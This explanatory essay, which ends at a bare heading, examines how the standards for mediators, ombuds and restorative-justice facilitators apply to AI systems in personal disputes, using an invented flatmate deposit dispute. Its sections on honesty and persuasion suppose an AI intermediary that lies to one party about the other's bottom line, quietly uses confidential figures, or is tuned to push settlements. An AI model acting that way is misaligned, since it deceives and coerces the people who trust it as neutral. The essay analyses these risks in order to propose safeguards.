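# AI as a mediator in personal disputes: what the standards of mediators, ombuds and restorative justice imply

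## What mediators, ombuds and restorative-justice facilitators do, and where AI has entered

In mediation, organizational ombuds work and restorative justice, a third party helps people deal with a conflict without deciding it for them. Mediators work on divorces, quarrels between neighbours, commercial claims and many other disputes. Ombuds work inside organizations such as universities, companies and international agencies. Restorative-justice facilitators bring together people who have been harmed and the people responsible, most often after a crime. All three occupations have written standards on what the third party owes the people in the dispute.

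People now also take quarrels with partners, relatives, flatmates and colleagues to AI systems. Here, "AI intermediary" means any AI system that takes part in a dispute between people, whether it advises one of them, carries messages, talks to both or suggests terms. Whether the standards for mediators, ombuds and restorative-justice facilitators fit such a system depends on what these people do and why, so this section describes their work first.

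### Mediation

Mediation is a voluntary process in which a third party with no power to decide the dispute helps the parties reach their own agreement. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution require the mediator to be impartial, help the parties communicate and negotiate, and promote decisions that they make freely. Lawyers, relatives, advocates and experts may also attend, but only the parties need to consent to a settlement.

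A mediator may lead the conversation, ask awkward questions, meet each side alone and recommend another process, such as arbitration or counselling, if mediation seems unsuitable. She may not impose an outcome, pressure anyone into one, or knowingly misstate an important fact to get a deal. She should not tie her fee to the result.

A judge hears both sides and issues a binding decision, but a mediation ends at an impasse if the parties do not agree. A lawyer advises one client and pursues that client's interests, whereas a mediator has to help all the parties. Mediation is harder for outsiders to distinguish from therapy, since a good mediation can calm people down and sometimes mends a relationship, but the mediator's job is to work on the dispute rather than treat a person. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) allows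 a mediator to give information that her training or experience equips her to give, but prohibits her from providing therapy or legal advice.

### The organizational ombuds

An organizational ombuds works inside an organization and hears its members' concerns independently, impartially, informally and confidentially. (The public ombudsman who investigates citizens' complaints against a government holds a different office.) The person who comes to the ombuds, usually alone, is called the visitor. Suppose an employee believes that her manager passes her over because of an old argument. The ombuds listens, explains which formal channels exist and helps her work out what she could do. With her permission, the ombuds may also speak to the manager or bring the two of them together, but is free to decline if this seems unwise.

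Professional standards strictly limit what an ombuds may do. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions* (2026) sets the current wording of those standards beside proposed changes. Under the current wording, an ombuds does not adjudicate, make business or policy decisions, take part in disciplinary or grievance procedures, or conduct formal investigations. Talking to the ombuds also does not normally put the employer on notice of a complaint. An employee who wants the company to be formally aware of her claim must take it elsewhere, and the ombuds can tell her where.

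Unlike a judge, an ombuds does not decide disputes. Ombuds and lawyers both often meet privately with one side of a conflict, but a lawyer takes that side, while the International Ombuds Association forbids ombuds to advocate for anyone and requires them to consider fairly everyone the matter may affect, including the manager who is not in the room. An ombuds also has to think about the organization, whereas a therapist would attend to the visitor's own wellbeing. If five visitors from one department describe the same conduct, the ombuds can raise the pattern with the leadership without identifying any of them.

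### Restorative justice

Restorative justice is a voluntary process in which those harmed and those responsible discuss the harm and how to repair it, with a facilitator's help. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)8* (2018) covers several restorative justice methods, including victim-offender mediation, family group conferences and peacemaking circles. The participants can talk directly or through the facilitator, and relatives, supporters or community members may join.

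A restorative process presupposes that somebody did harm, whereas two people in a mediation may disagree about nearly everything, including who wronged whom. The *Basic principles on the use of restorative justice programmes in criminal matters* (2002), which the United Nations Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) annexed to a resolution, require enough evidence to charge the offender and the free consent of both sides, who should normally agree on the basic facts. The facilitator is still impartial, showing equal concern for both people and putting neither one's interests first, but need not be neutral about whether the harm took place.

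In restorative justice, the judge often keeps a role. A court or prosecutor may refer the case, supervise the result or take the case back if the parties fail to agree, but the facilitator does not pass sentence. The facilitator also does not replace a lawyer, and both victim and offender may consult one, subject to national law. Someone who needs treatment for trauma or addiction may be referred to a service that provides it.

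Both texts concern crime, which most domestic quarrels don't involve. Applying restorative ideas to a row between flatmates therefore extends them beyond crime, as schools and workplaces have done before. This makes most sense when one person accepts that they hurt the other and the two still have to work out what to do about it.

### One ordinary mediation

In an invented example, Ana and Ben share a two-bedroom flat, and only Ana's name is on the lease. Ben gave her a £900 deposit when he moved in a year ago, and they put nothing in writing apart from a few texts. Ana starts work at six. Ben plays online games with friends until one or two in the morning and blames the thin walls for the noise. After a bad week, he says he will leave at the end of the month and wants his £900 back. Ana says she is keeping it because he burnt the kitchen worktop and, in her view, made her lose months of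 sleep. Ben says the burn was there when he moved in.

Ana and Ben are not in equal positions. Ana holds the money and the lease, so Ben has to ask her, and she can refuse. Ben pays half the rent until he moves out.

Ana calls a mediation service about her dispute with Ben. At this first stage, called intake, the mediator checks that she has no tie to Ana or Ben that could put her impartiality in doubt, and contacts Ben. She explains to both that she will not decide anything, that either can stop at any time, and that there is no agreement unless both want it. She also tells them what mediation costs, what she will keep confidential, and what the exceptions are.

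The mediator next screens Ana and Ben, asking each of them separately and in confidence about abuse and other barriers to taking part freely. She checks whether either is afraid of the other, unable to say no, struggling with written English, or so short of money that they would accept any offer. The 2025 family standards require a mediator to screen before the process begins and to stay alert for these problems throughout. Two flatmates who are not a family would fall under the 2005 Model Standards, which contain no general duty to screen and oblige a mediator to act only once she learns of abuse. If the answers worry her, she can keep the two in separate rooms and walk between them (shuttle mediation), move the talks online, or advise against mediating. Ana and Ben are annoyed with each other but not afraid, and both sign an agreement to mediate.

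The mediator opens by repeating the ground rules, and Ana and Ben each tell their side without interruption. Then they talk to each other. Much of the mediator's work in this joint session is helping them move from their demands to the reasons behind them. Ana demands £900, but a good part of what she wants is for Ben to concede that the noise was real. It turns out that Ben had read her silence in the mornings as contempt, when in fact she was half asleep.

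The talks stall over the money, so the mediator proposes a caucus, a private meeting with each party. She keeps what each party tells her from the other unless she has permission to share it. Ana admits that she has spent the deposit and can find only £600 this month. Ben says that he has a new room waiting and needs £600 by the first of the month to secure it, but cares much less about when the rest arrives. The mediator now knows that a deal is within reach, though neither Ana nor Ben can see it, and she may not tell either one about the other's position without permission. She can, however, ask Ben whether she may raise the idea of two instalments with Ana.

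He agrees, and with everyone back in one room they look at options. They decide that Ana will pay £600 on the day Ben leaves and £150 a month later, and keep £150 towards the worktop. Until he goes, Ben will wear a headset and keep his voice down after eleven. The mediator writes up the agreement. In a family case, the 2025 family standards would also call for giving the parties time to reflect before signing and telling them that an independent lawyer should review the text. For Ana and Ben, a lawyer might cost more than the sum in dispute.

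If they had reached an impasse, Ben could still have sued for his deposit and Ana could have defended the claim. If the service required a report, the mediator could have told it whether both turned up and whether they settled, but she should have kept their behavior confidential.

### Facilitative and evaluative styles

Mediators differ in how much of their own opinion they give at the options stage. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk and find their own options, and might ask Ana how she would prove that the burn was new, then leave her to think about it. An evaluative mediator assesses the parties' positions and suggests terms, and might tell Ana that her claim looks weak without an inventory from the day Ben moved in, and that £750 would be a sensible figure to return. Many mediators do some of each.

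The standards leave room for both, though they lean towards the first. The 2005 Model Standards define mediation mainly as helping the parties communicate and negotiate, and they list "neutral evaluation" among the other processes a mediator may recommend. But under the 2025 family standards, a mediator must tell the parties that they may turn down any proposal, including her own, so the standards clearly allow for mediators who make proposals. She should also explain her style before they begin, so that people who want an opinion do not hire a mediator who gives none, or the reverse.

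Restorative justice is closer to the facilitative end. The Council of Europe says agreements should be based as far as possible on the parties' own ideas. It says facilitators should intervene only if the parties ask or if terms are clearly disproportionate, unrealistic or unfair, and should then explain and record why they intervened.

### The standing of the standards

None of the five sets of standards is a statute, and they differ in how much weight they carry.

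The 2005 Model Standards revise a 1994 text, and all three sponsoring bodies approved the revision between 9 August and 8 September 2005. They apply to mediators in every field. They have no force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them, but the drafters warned mediators that others might treat them as a standard of care, the measure of whether a mediator did the job properly. In the standards, "shall" marks a practice that the mediator must follow, and "should" marks one that the mediator may depart from only for very strong reasons. The family standards use both words similarly and add "may" for practices left to professional judgment.

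The family standards go back further, to 1984. That year the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts, a body of professionals who work with separating families, issued the first version after three symposia with delegates from more than thirty organizations. A second version followed in 2000. In 2022 the association and the American Bar Association's family law section set up a task force to revise it, partly because it offered no guidance on technology. The task force finished in May 2025.

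Its reporter, the law professor Donna Erez-Navot, wrote in *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* that the House of Delegates, the American Bar Association's policy-making assembly, would consider the text in February 2026. The House met on 9 February, but the American Bar Association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026), which lists that day's votes, contains no item on family mediation. The 2025 text therefore has a different standing from the 2000 version, which the House approved. It rests on endorsements from the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts, the Association for Conflict Resolution, the Academy of Professional Family Mediators and the councils of two American Bar Association sections. Like the 2005 standards, it is not legally binding until a court or regulator adopts it.

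At the same meeting, the House did pass the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), which urges all states to adopt an Organizational Ombuds Practices Act. This model law sets out the duties and limits of ombuds programs and protects what visitors tell them, but it has no legal force in a state until the legislature passes it. The International Ombuds Association's *In Practice* reports that the two associations have formed a joint taskforce to work out how to win adoption state by state.

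The International Ombuds Association is revising its standards for ombuds. According to its *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics* (2026), the association approved an overhaul in 2022, began a narrower "clarification review" in 2025 and consulted members in early 2026. It published a final draft in June, with comments due by 16 July and a board decision to follow. The association announced no adoption on its blog between June and October 2026, so the 2022 text appears to remain in place.

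The draft goes further than the word "clarification" suggests. According to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), an organization could no longer claim to follow the standards while leaving out provisions it dislikes. Similarly, the 2005 Model Standards forbid a mediator from labeling another procedure mediation to gain mediation's legal protection. Both rules would matter to a company that wanted to sell a chatbot as an ombuds or a mediator.

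The two restorative-justice texts are addressed to governments and agencies more than to individual facilitators. On 24 July 2002, the Economic and Social Council took note of the Basic Principles and encouraged member states to draw on them, which is soft wording even for an international text. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted its recommendation on 3 October 2018, building on a 1999 recommendation about mediation in penal matters. It is more detailed than the UN text, but the European Forum for Restorative Justice, which advised during the drafting, says its limitation is that it is not binding.

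All these texts were written with human intermediaries in mind. The 2005 Model Standards are guidelines for "persons mediating", and the UN Basic Principles define a facilitator as "a person". Only the family standards mention artificial intelligence, and they treat it as a tool the mediator uses. None of these texts was written to address what an AI intermediary owes to Ana and Ben, so an answer has to come from the purpose of each rule.

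### Four roles for an AI intermediary

An AI system can take part in the quarrel over the flat in four quite different ways.

AI can advise one party. Ana describes the dispute to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and asks what to do, while Ben is absent and may never hear of it. People already do this with relationship trouble. *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (bdnews24.com, 2026), which summarizes an article in The Independent, describes "dry chatting", in which someone rehearses a delicate conversation with an AI system, or takes its advice, before raising the matter with the other person. Some then quote the chatbot's answer in the argument to support their side.

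It is harder to say how many people do this. Elinor Harvey, a psychotherapist and clinical director at the Relationship Therapy Practice, told The Independent that over six months she had seen a sharp increase in clients who brought up AI when they discussed their relationships. Her remark is good evidence that the practice now comes up in therapy, but it doesn't show how common it is in the population. A therapist's clients are also an unrepresentative sample, since it leaves out couples who ask a chatbot, make up and never book an appointment.

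The second role is rewriting messages between the parties. Ben types "you're a thief and I'll see you in court", and the software suggests "I need the deposit back and I'm worried we won't agree". Separated parents have had broadly similar message filters for years. OurFamilyWizard, a messaging service for them, built ToneMeter, which flags heated wording in a draft and leaves the sender to decide what to send. Leaving that decision to the sender keeps the filter's role close to an adviser's. If a filter changed Ben's words in transit, it would stand between him and Ana, as a shuttle mediator does, and she might not know whose words she was reading.

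When an AI system facilitates with both parties present, it does what the mediator did in the joint session. It invites each party to speak, restates what they said and asks about the reasons behind their demands. This doesn't require a special product. In November 2025, OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT, which let several people share one conversation with the model, so Ana and Ben could use one. But the feature is general-purpose, so intake, private screening and an agreement to mediate would happen only if somebody thought to add them.

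In the last role, the AI proposes terms. Ana and Ben each enter their version of events, and the system suggests that Ana return £750. Australia's amica also proposes terms, but for larger stakes. The country's legal aid commissions launched it in 2020 for separating couples, who enter their property and circumstances and receive a suggested division. Mediators would call amica evaluative. It is not a judge, because the couple can reject its suggestion.

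These roles have different human counterparts, and therefore different duties. An adviser to one party resembles a lawyer if it takes Ana's side and an ombuds if it also considers Ben, and a user can't easily tell which one she has. The facilitator and the proposer correspond roughly to the two styles of mediation. Human third parties also have to keep such roles apart, and the 2005 Model Standards require a mediator who wants to take on a further role in the same dispute to first explain what would change and get the parties' consent. A general chatbot can move from one role to the next within a few lines. Ana asks it how she should feel about the noise, then has it soften a text to Ben, then asks what sum would be fair, all without anyone asking Ben.

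## Self-determination: how far a persuasive third party may push

Self-determination is the parties' right to decide freely, and with enough information, whether to take part in a mediation and what to agree to. Both sets of mediation standards open with it. Standard I of the 2005 Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution describes it as coming to "a voluntary, uncoerced decision" through free and informed choices about process and outcome. Ana and Ben therefore exercise it when they pick a mediator, when they decide whether to sit in one room, and when one of them walks out, as well as when they sign an agreement.

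The same standard prohibits a mediator from undermining that freedom to raise her settlement rate, earn a larger fee or satisfy her ego, or because court staff pressure her. The standard acknowledges that she cannot personally guarantee a free and informed choice, but she should tell the parties, where appropriate, that other professionals could help them decide. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' 2025 family standards say more bluntly that the mediator "shall never pressure parties into settlement". She must also encourage the parties to come up with their own options.

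The 2025 text has separate standards for informed decision-making and self-determination. The mediator has to make sure the parties can get the information they need, and should leave them time to consult lawyers, financial experts or friends. A party can choose freely without knowing enough, as when Ben accepts £450 of his £900 claim without pressure because he wrongly believes a court would give him nothing. But suppose he knows exactly what his claim is worth, and signs because the mediator kept arguing for an hour after he asked to stop. More information would not help him then, and providing it through another hour of argument would make things worse.

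### How court programs thinned the idea

American advocates of mediation in the 1970s and early 1980s expected the parties to speak for themselves, choose the norms that mattered to them, invent the options and make the final decision. In *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2001), the law professor Nancy Welsh argued that the parties kept little beyond the final decision once courts adopted the process. Lawyers did the talking, applied legal norms and drew up the options, often with a mediator who was also a lawyer, and the client picked one as a consumer would. Courts wanted to close cases, and some mediators responded with "muscle mediation", attacking the weaknesses of a party's case to win a settlement.

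Her main example is *Allen v. Leal*. A police officer in Bellaire, Texas, shot and killed the 17-year-old son of Noel and Rebecca Allen, and the parents sued. On a Saturday in July 1998, they were in mediation from 10:30 a.m. until about 6:45 p.m. Their lawyer later told the court that the mediator had said perhaps forty times that they had "zero chance" and that the case would destroy their family. By his account, when they refused to sign, the mediator kept pressing them for another hour and a half. They signed, then phoned their lawyer at about 11 that night to withdraw. The mediator testified that he was obliged to point out the risks of going to court.

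The federal judge wrote that bullying is not acceptable conduct for a mediator, but he was harshest about the parents, the Allens, and their "frontal attack on the mediation process itself". He did not rule on whether the settlement bound them. A state court later enforced it, but the Allens had not argued coercion there.

Welsh explained that judges who hear a claim of coercion look for threats or sanctions, and relentless argument contains neither. Undue influence, a contract law doctrine, seems a better fit because it covers unfair persuasion by someone a party has reason to trust, but she doubted it would help much in practice. In *Olam v. Congress Mortgage Co.*, a woman said that she had been in pain and very hungry during a mediation that ran from 9 a.m. until 1 a.m. the next day, and that she had not read or understood what she signed. The court held that even if true, this would not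 amount to excessive pressure.

Welsh described the number of complaints as small but growing. Her cases show that ethical codes can fail to stop this kind of pressure, but they don't show how often mediators apply it.

### Whether a mediator should give an opinion

The Allens' mediator pushed them with an evaluation, his opinion of their chances in court. Some mediators think they should never give one. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, by the law professor Leonard Riskin (1996), started much of that debate by placing mediators on a grid. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative, and the other from a narrow to a broad definition of the problem. In a narrow mediation Ana and Ben would discuss the £900, and in a broad one they would also discuss why they stopped speaking in the mornings. Riskin meant the grid to help people choose a mediator, but in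 it he also treated evaluation as a legitimate part of the job.

Kovach and Love (1996), in *"Evaluative" Mediation Is An Oxymoron*, responded to an earlier version of his scheme. They argued that an opinion on the merits nearly always favors one side, which puts the mediator's neutrality at risk and leads the parties to try to win the mediator over instead of trying to understand each other. Kovach and Love also pointed out that judges evaluate within legal standards and ethical norms, which mediators don't have. In their example, a shipping company's general counsel flew from New York to Florida ready to settle with a union. The mediator warned the company that it had no chance on appeal, after which the union refused to move and the lawyer left in disgust. The company won after several years and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

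That bad opinion was expensive, but it barely limited the company's freedom to decide. Its lawyer had his own analysis and could afford to leave. The Allens had a lawyer too, but they were grieving and afraid of financial ruin. An opinion seems to threaten consent mainly when the listener can't weigh it or get away from it, which is more a reason to put conditions on evaluation than to ban it. Welsh herself thought that an evaluation could educate the parties if they stayed in control of the process.

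Love and Cooley (2005), in *The Intersection of Evaluation by Mediators and Informed Consent*, asked what warnings the parties should get before a mediator gives an opinion. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, by the mediator Ellen Waldman (2026), reports that North Carolina's guidance in 1999 was that mediators should never express an opinion on a proposal. The state's current standards allow one as a last resort, if a party asks for it. Riskin later renamed his categories "directive" and "elicitive", as ADR Times' *The Riskin Grid* recounts. The new terms are more useful here because they describe how hard the mediator steers.

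Ana and Ben have no lawyers. If an AI system gives them a figure, it may be the only outside opinion they ever hear.

### Honesty about the other side's bottom line

A mediator who never gives an opinion can still steer the parties through what she reports from the other room. During caucuses, each side depends on her for news of the other.

Suppose Ana and Ben are bargaining over how much of the £900 she will keep for the worktop. Ana tells the mediator privately that she would take £300, but the mediator tells Ben that she will not go below £450. Ben agrees to £450, which ends the dispute but leaves him £150 worse off than he needed to be. He made the decision without being threatened, but he based it on a false statement from the one person he had no reason to doubt.

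The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518*, issued by its ethics committee on 15 October 2025, rules this out for lawyers who mediate. If Ana had her own lawyer, that lawyer could bluff by telling Ben that £450 was her minimum, because the profession's Model Rules do not ordinarily treat a client's settlement intentions as a "material fact". The committee applied the general rule against dishonesty to mediators without this exception for advocates, because people expect some bluffing from the other side and discount it, but trust what a neutral tells them. This reversed its 2006 view that the rule should not demand more truthfulness of a lawyer acting as a mediator than of one acting as an advocate.

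The mediator does not have to reveal the £300, and she may not reveal it without Ana's consent. If Ana has told her to ask for £450, she can pass that on as Ana's position, but she can't add that she believes it or that Ben will get nothing better. Waldman points out that this affects some common practices. For example, people tend to value an idea less when it comes from their opponent, so mediators learn to present one party's idea as their own. Under the opinion, mediators must word even this small fiction carefully.

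The committee also said that a lawyer-mediator should not tell a party that a settlement is in his best interest, because he might mistake the mediator for his lawyer. The mediator may predict how a court would rule and may give truthful information that makes the right choice obvious. Waldman doubts that this distinction makes much difference. As she reads it, a mediator may say that a court would probably award between $250,000 and $500,000, but not that the party should therefore accept the $400,000 on offer. Most people would infer that advice from the estimate.

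Opinion 518 governs lawyers, so it does not apply to a chatbot. But the committee's reasoning rests on people's trust in a neutral, so it applies equally to an AI intermediary that people take to be neutral. A system that talks to Ana and Ben separately could tell the same lie about the £450. It could also mislead Ben without saying anything false. If it has read Ana's private bottom line of £300 and then suggests £300 as a fair figure, Ben can't tell whether the figure comes from an assessment of the worktop or from Ana's bottom line.

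### Whether a persuasive AI endangers consent

A developer can at least prohibit lies. It is harder to say what to do about a system that tells no lies and is extremely good at bringing people round. The worry runs like this:

1. An agreement binds morally only if the parties made it freely.
2. AI systems can substantially shift people's views and choices.
3. People rarely notice the steering.
4. So an AI system that suggests terms endangers consent more than a human mediator does.

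The claim that only free agreements bind is easier to defend if it means that an agreement loses its moral force when somebody obtained it by wrongful means, such as threats, deception or abuse of trust. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because almost no settlement would bind anyone if every pressure cancelled consent. Ben needs £600 by the first of the month, and this will affect whatever he signs, yet he could hardly tear up the agreement later on that ground. In Indisputably's *Are You in Favor of Self-Determination in Mediation?*, the legal scholar John Lande calls self-determination an admirable but unattainable ideal, and suggests aiming for the best decision-making possible in the circumstances. The narrower claim is enough for the argument, because a mediator's influence depends on trust.

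The evidence that AI can shift people's views is strong, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first two, AI moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters reached 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

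In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words at a time, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Among people who rated the same proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

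The fading of an AI's persuasive effect is less reassuring for a settlement than for public opinion. Ben would sign at the end of the conversation, when the AI's influence is strongest, and might be bound by the terms long after its arguments had stopped convincing him.

A trial from the UK government's AI Security Institute comes closer to personal disputes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British residents to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The figure was 70.5% for conversations about relationships, and 62% even for problems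 in the most severe category. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution.

These are self-reports, and people often ask for advice on something they have half decided to do. The trial also had no human advisers, so it doesn't show whether a friend would have had as much influence as GPT-4o. Still, it is good evidence that people take a chatbot's advice on personal matters seriously. Those who got advice ended up with no better well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies.

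There is less evidence on whether people notice the steering. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. But a person can miss a false claim and still notice that somebody is arguing for one side. People also pay some attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. The persuasion experiments did not test quieter ways an AI mediator could steer, such as putting one option first or leaving Ben's best point out of a summary.

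Whether an AI system that suggests terms endangers consent more than a human mediator does depends on the kind of pressure. Human mediators push too, as *Allen v. Leal* shows, and *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2005) adds that many courts make people try mediation before they can proceed with a case. A human mediator can also apply some kinds of pressure that a chatbot can't, such as keeping tired people in a building until evening, whereas Ben can close a chat window. But the experiments suggest that a capable AI system can apply more pressure through argument than almost any person.

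Those systems were instructed to persuade, but an AI intermediary need not be. How persuasive it is depends heavily on how its developer trains and prompts it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, found that extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. A company that rewarded its system for the share of disputes it settled could make it very persuasive without intending to. It would also be building in the incentive that mediators are meant to resist under Standard I.

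Another reply is that persuasion by accurate information respects a person's choice. The American Bar Association's committee takes this view, and it is right about simple cases. If the AI tells Ben that a worktop repair costs about £150 and shows him two quotes, it has helped him decide. But the methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accuracy varied a lot between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. Still, 37 claims in a quarter of an hour are more than Ben could check, even if all of them were true.

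Most of this research is about politics, which is also a fair objection to applying it to Ben's dispute. Ben lived in the flat and doesn't need an AI system to tell him what happened there. Knowledge did protect people a little in the 2026 experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 among the better informed. But the settlement depends on what a court would decide, what a worktop costs and the least Ana would accept. Ben doesn't know any of these and would be relying on the third party for all of them.

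The argument is therefore convincing for an AI system that argues for a single set of terms as fast as it can, or one that its developer has rewarded for reaching settlements. It is much weaker for a system that sets out a few possibilities and leaves Ana and Ben to think them over.

### Safeguards that would meet the standard

An AI intermediary could start by asking Ana and Ben for their own ideas, as a mediator should under the family standards. Before offering a figure, it could ask whether they both want one. It could then give several options instead of a single figure: Ana keeps £150, Ben pays a repairer directly, or they get a quote and split it. Each option should come with the reasons for it and the main point against it, for both Ana and Ben. A list can also steer people, for example if all but one of the options are obviously bad, so developers would need to test whether people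 just pick the first option.

Keeping the AI's messages short and slow would also help. In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI to human length and speed cut its effect by about four points, though it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. A label telling people they are dealing with an AI is worth having for honesty's sake, but it offers weak protection. Participants in the advice trial knew the advice came from an AI, and most followed it anyway.

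Welsh (2017), in *Do You Believe in Magic?*, suggested online tools that inform people and help them think through their position before mediation begins. An AI system could do this well, and at that stage there are no proposed terms for it to push.

In 2001 Welsh proposed that mediated settlements become binding only after a three-day waiting period, which the parties could not waive. American law already gave people three days to cancel many door-to-door purchases, and Minnesota gave debtors and creditors 72 hours to revoke a mediated agreement. Welsh also expected the delay to discourage mediators from wearing people down, since the parties could cancel afterwards. Software could easily do this by holding the draft and asking Ana and Ben separately, three days later, whether they still want it. Nobody knows whether three days is long enough for an AI's influence to wear off, since Hackenburg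 and colleagues measured it immediately and then not again for months. Waiting is also a problem for Ben, who needs his £600 by the first. Ana could pay him the undisputed part straight away and leave the rest until the three days are up.

Leaving the mediation should be at least as easy as staying. The family standards require a mediator to tell everyone that they may withdraw at any time, and an AI system can keep that option on the screen throughout. It should not ask Ben three times whether he is sure, or tell Ana that he was the one who gave up. If he turns down £450, the system can ask why, but it should not argue for £450 again.

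## Impartiality and independence when both parties use the same AI

An AI system that never pressures Ana or Ben could still favor one of them. If both bring the quarrel to the same system, each has reason to ask whether it favors the other and whether someone with a stake in the result controls it. Mediators and ombuds treat the first concern, impartiality, and the second, independence, as separate duties, and an AI intermediary can meet one while failing the other.

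### Impartiality, neutrality, independence and equal outcomes

The 2025 family standards of the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts define impartiality roughly as freedom from favoritism or bias in word, action or appearance, with a commitment to help all the parties. Under the 2005 Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, a mediator must not be swayed by a person's personal characteristics, background, values and beliefs, or "performance at a mediation". If Ben rambles and loses his temper, the mediator still owes him and Ana the same help.

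Neutrality is closer to having no views, or keeping them to oneself. A mediator who tells Ana that her claim for the worktop looks weak is not neutral, but she is impartial if she would have said the same to Ben in Ana's place. In Britain, the Family Mediation Council's *Code of Practice for Family Mediators* (2025) has separate clauses for neutrality and impartiality. The mediator must stay neutral about the outcome, so she may not steer people towards a result she prefers, even by predicting what a court would do. She must also be even-handed between the parties. An evaluative mediator who urged Ana and Ben to settle on £750 would breach the neutrality clause, however fairly she had arrived at the figure.

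Independence is freedom from control by an employer, a funder or anyone else with an interest in the dispute. A mediator paid by Ana's letting agent might be fair to Ben, but he would still have good reason to object. The *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators Draft* (2026) from the Civil Mediation Council (CMC), another British body, requires mediators to be impartial and independent, and to be seen to be so.

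Impartiality also doesn't require equal outcomes. If Ben produces a dated photograph of the burn from the day he moved in, Ana may well end up returning all £900. An AI system that ignored the photograph and suggested £450 each would be biased.

The International Ombuds Association renamed its "Neutrality" standard "Impartial" after a task force consulted practitioners. *Proposed Revisions to Standards of Practice and Ethical Principles* explains that many of them found "neutrality" confusing and thought it made them sound passive, when part of their job is to actively promote fair process. Both the current standards and the association's January 2026 proposals still include "neutral" in the phrase "impartial, neutral, and unbiased resource".

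### The critique of neutrality

In *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality*, the law professor Carol Izumi (2010) applied psychological research on automatic associations with social groups to human mediators, and concluded that neutrality is neither clearly understood nor achieved. She urged mediators to "own up" to this and change how they think and act. Mulcahy (2001) made a more radical criticism in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*. Drawing on a study of community mediation, she argued that neutrality could make existing inequalities worse, and asked whether mediators should adopt an "ethic of partiality" instead.

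Evidence of biased mediators supports Izumi, but it doesn't establish Mulcahy's point that even a mediator who achieved neutrality might do harm. If the mediator does nothing while a confident party talks over a timid one, the confident party benefits. Passivity is clearly a poor way to be fair, though how far a mediator should go in helping the weaker party is a separate question.

One alternative is to side with each party in turn. The mediator helps Ana make her case as well as possible, then does the same for Ben. Scholars call this equidistance. *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation* (Feer, 1992) reports that Rifkin, Millen and Cobb treated neutrality as impartiality combined with equidistance, and found this paradoxical because the two contradict each other. Feer replied that equidistance doesn't belong in the definition. He seems right about the definition, but the practice may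 be worth having under another name. It is compatible with impartiality if both people get equally good help.

When a mediator talks with one party, it can look like bias to the party waiting for their turn. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker's *Disputing Neutrality* analyzes a videotaped small-claims mediation in which a disputant accused the mediator of bias. Such a recording is unusual, because people who think a mediator is biased rarely tell her, and hardly ever during the session. A mediator therefore can't conclude much from hearing no complaints.

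Gibson, Thompson and Bazerman (1996), in *Shortcomings of neutrality in mediation*, proposed replacing neutrality with opinionated advice based on the same principles for both sides. Their mediator would push for agreement only if some terms would leave both people better off than no deal, look for terms that can't be improved for one person without hurting the other, and help them think about fairness.

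An AI system could take Ana's side and then Ben's more evenly than most people could. It could talk privately with each, with the same instructions and number of questions, and it wouldn't get tired before reaching Ben. But identical instructions don't guarantee identical treatment, and people can't easily notice the difference.

In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 12 students in Taiwan acted out a disagreement about resources in a chat that included an AI system called Spritz. Spritz questioned them privately and posted anonymous summaries to the group. The students called it a "secretary" and a "mediator", and they linked its neutrality to how it set their views side by side. They were less sure it would be neutral when they imagined it giving advice or challenging them. The study was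 tiny and the argument was scripted, but the results suggest that people judge an AI system's neutrality by its role. A system that only summarizes can still favor one side, though.

### Running the same dispute twice

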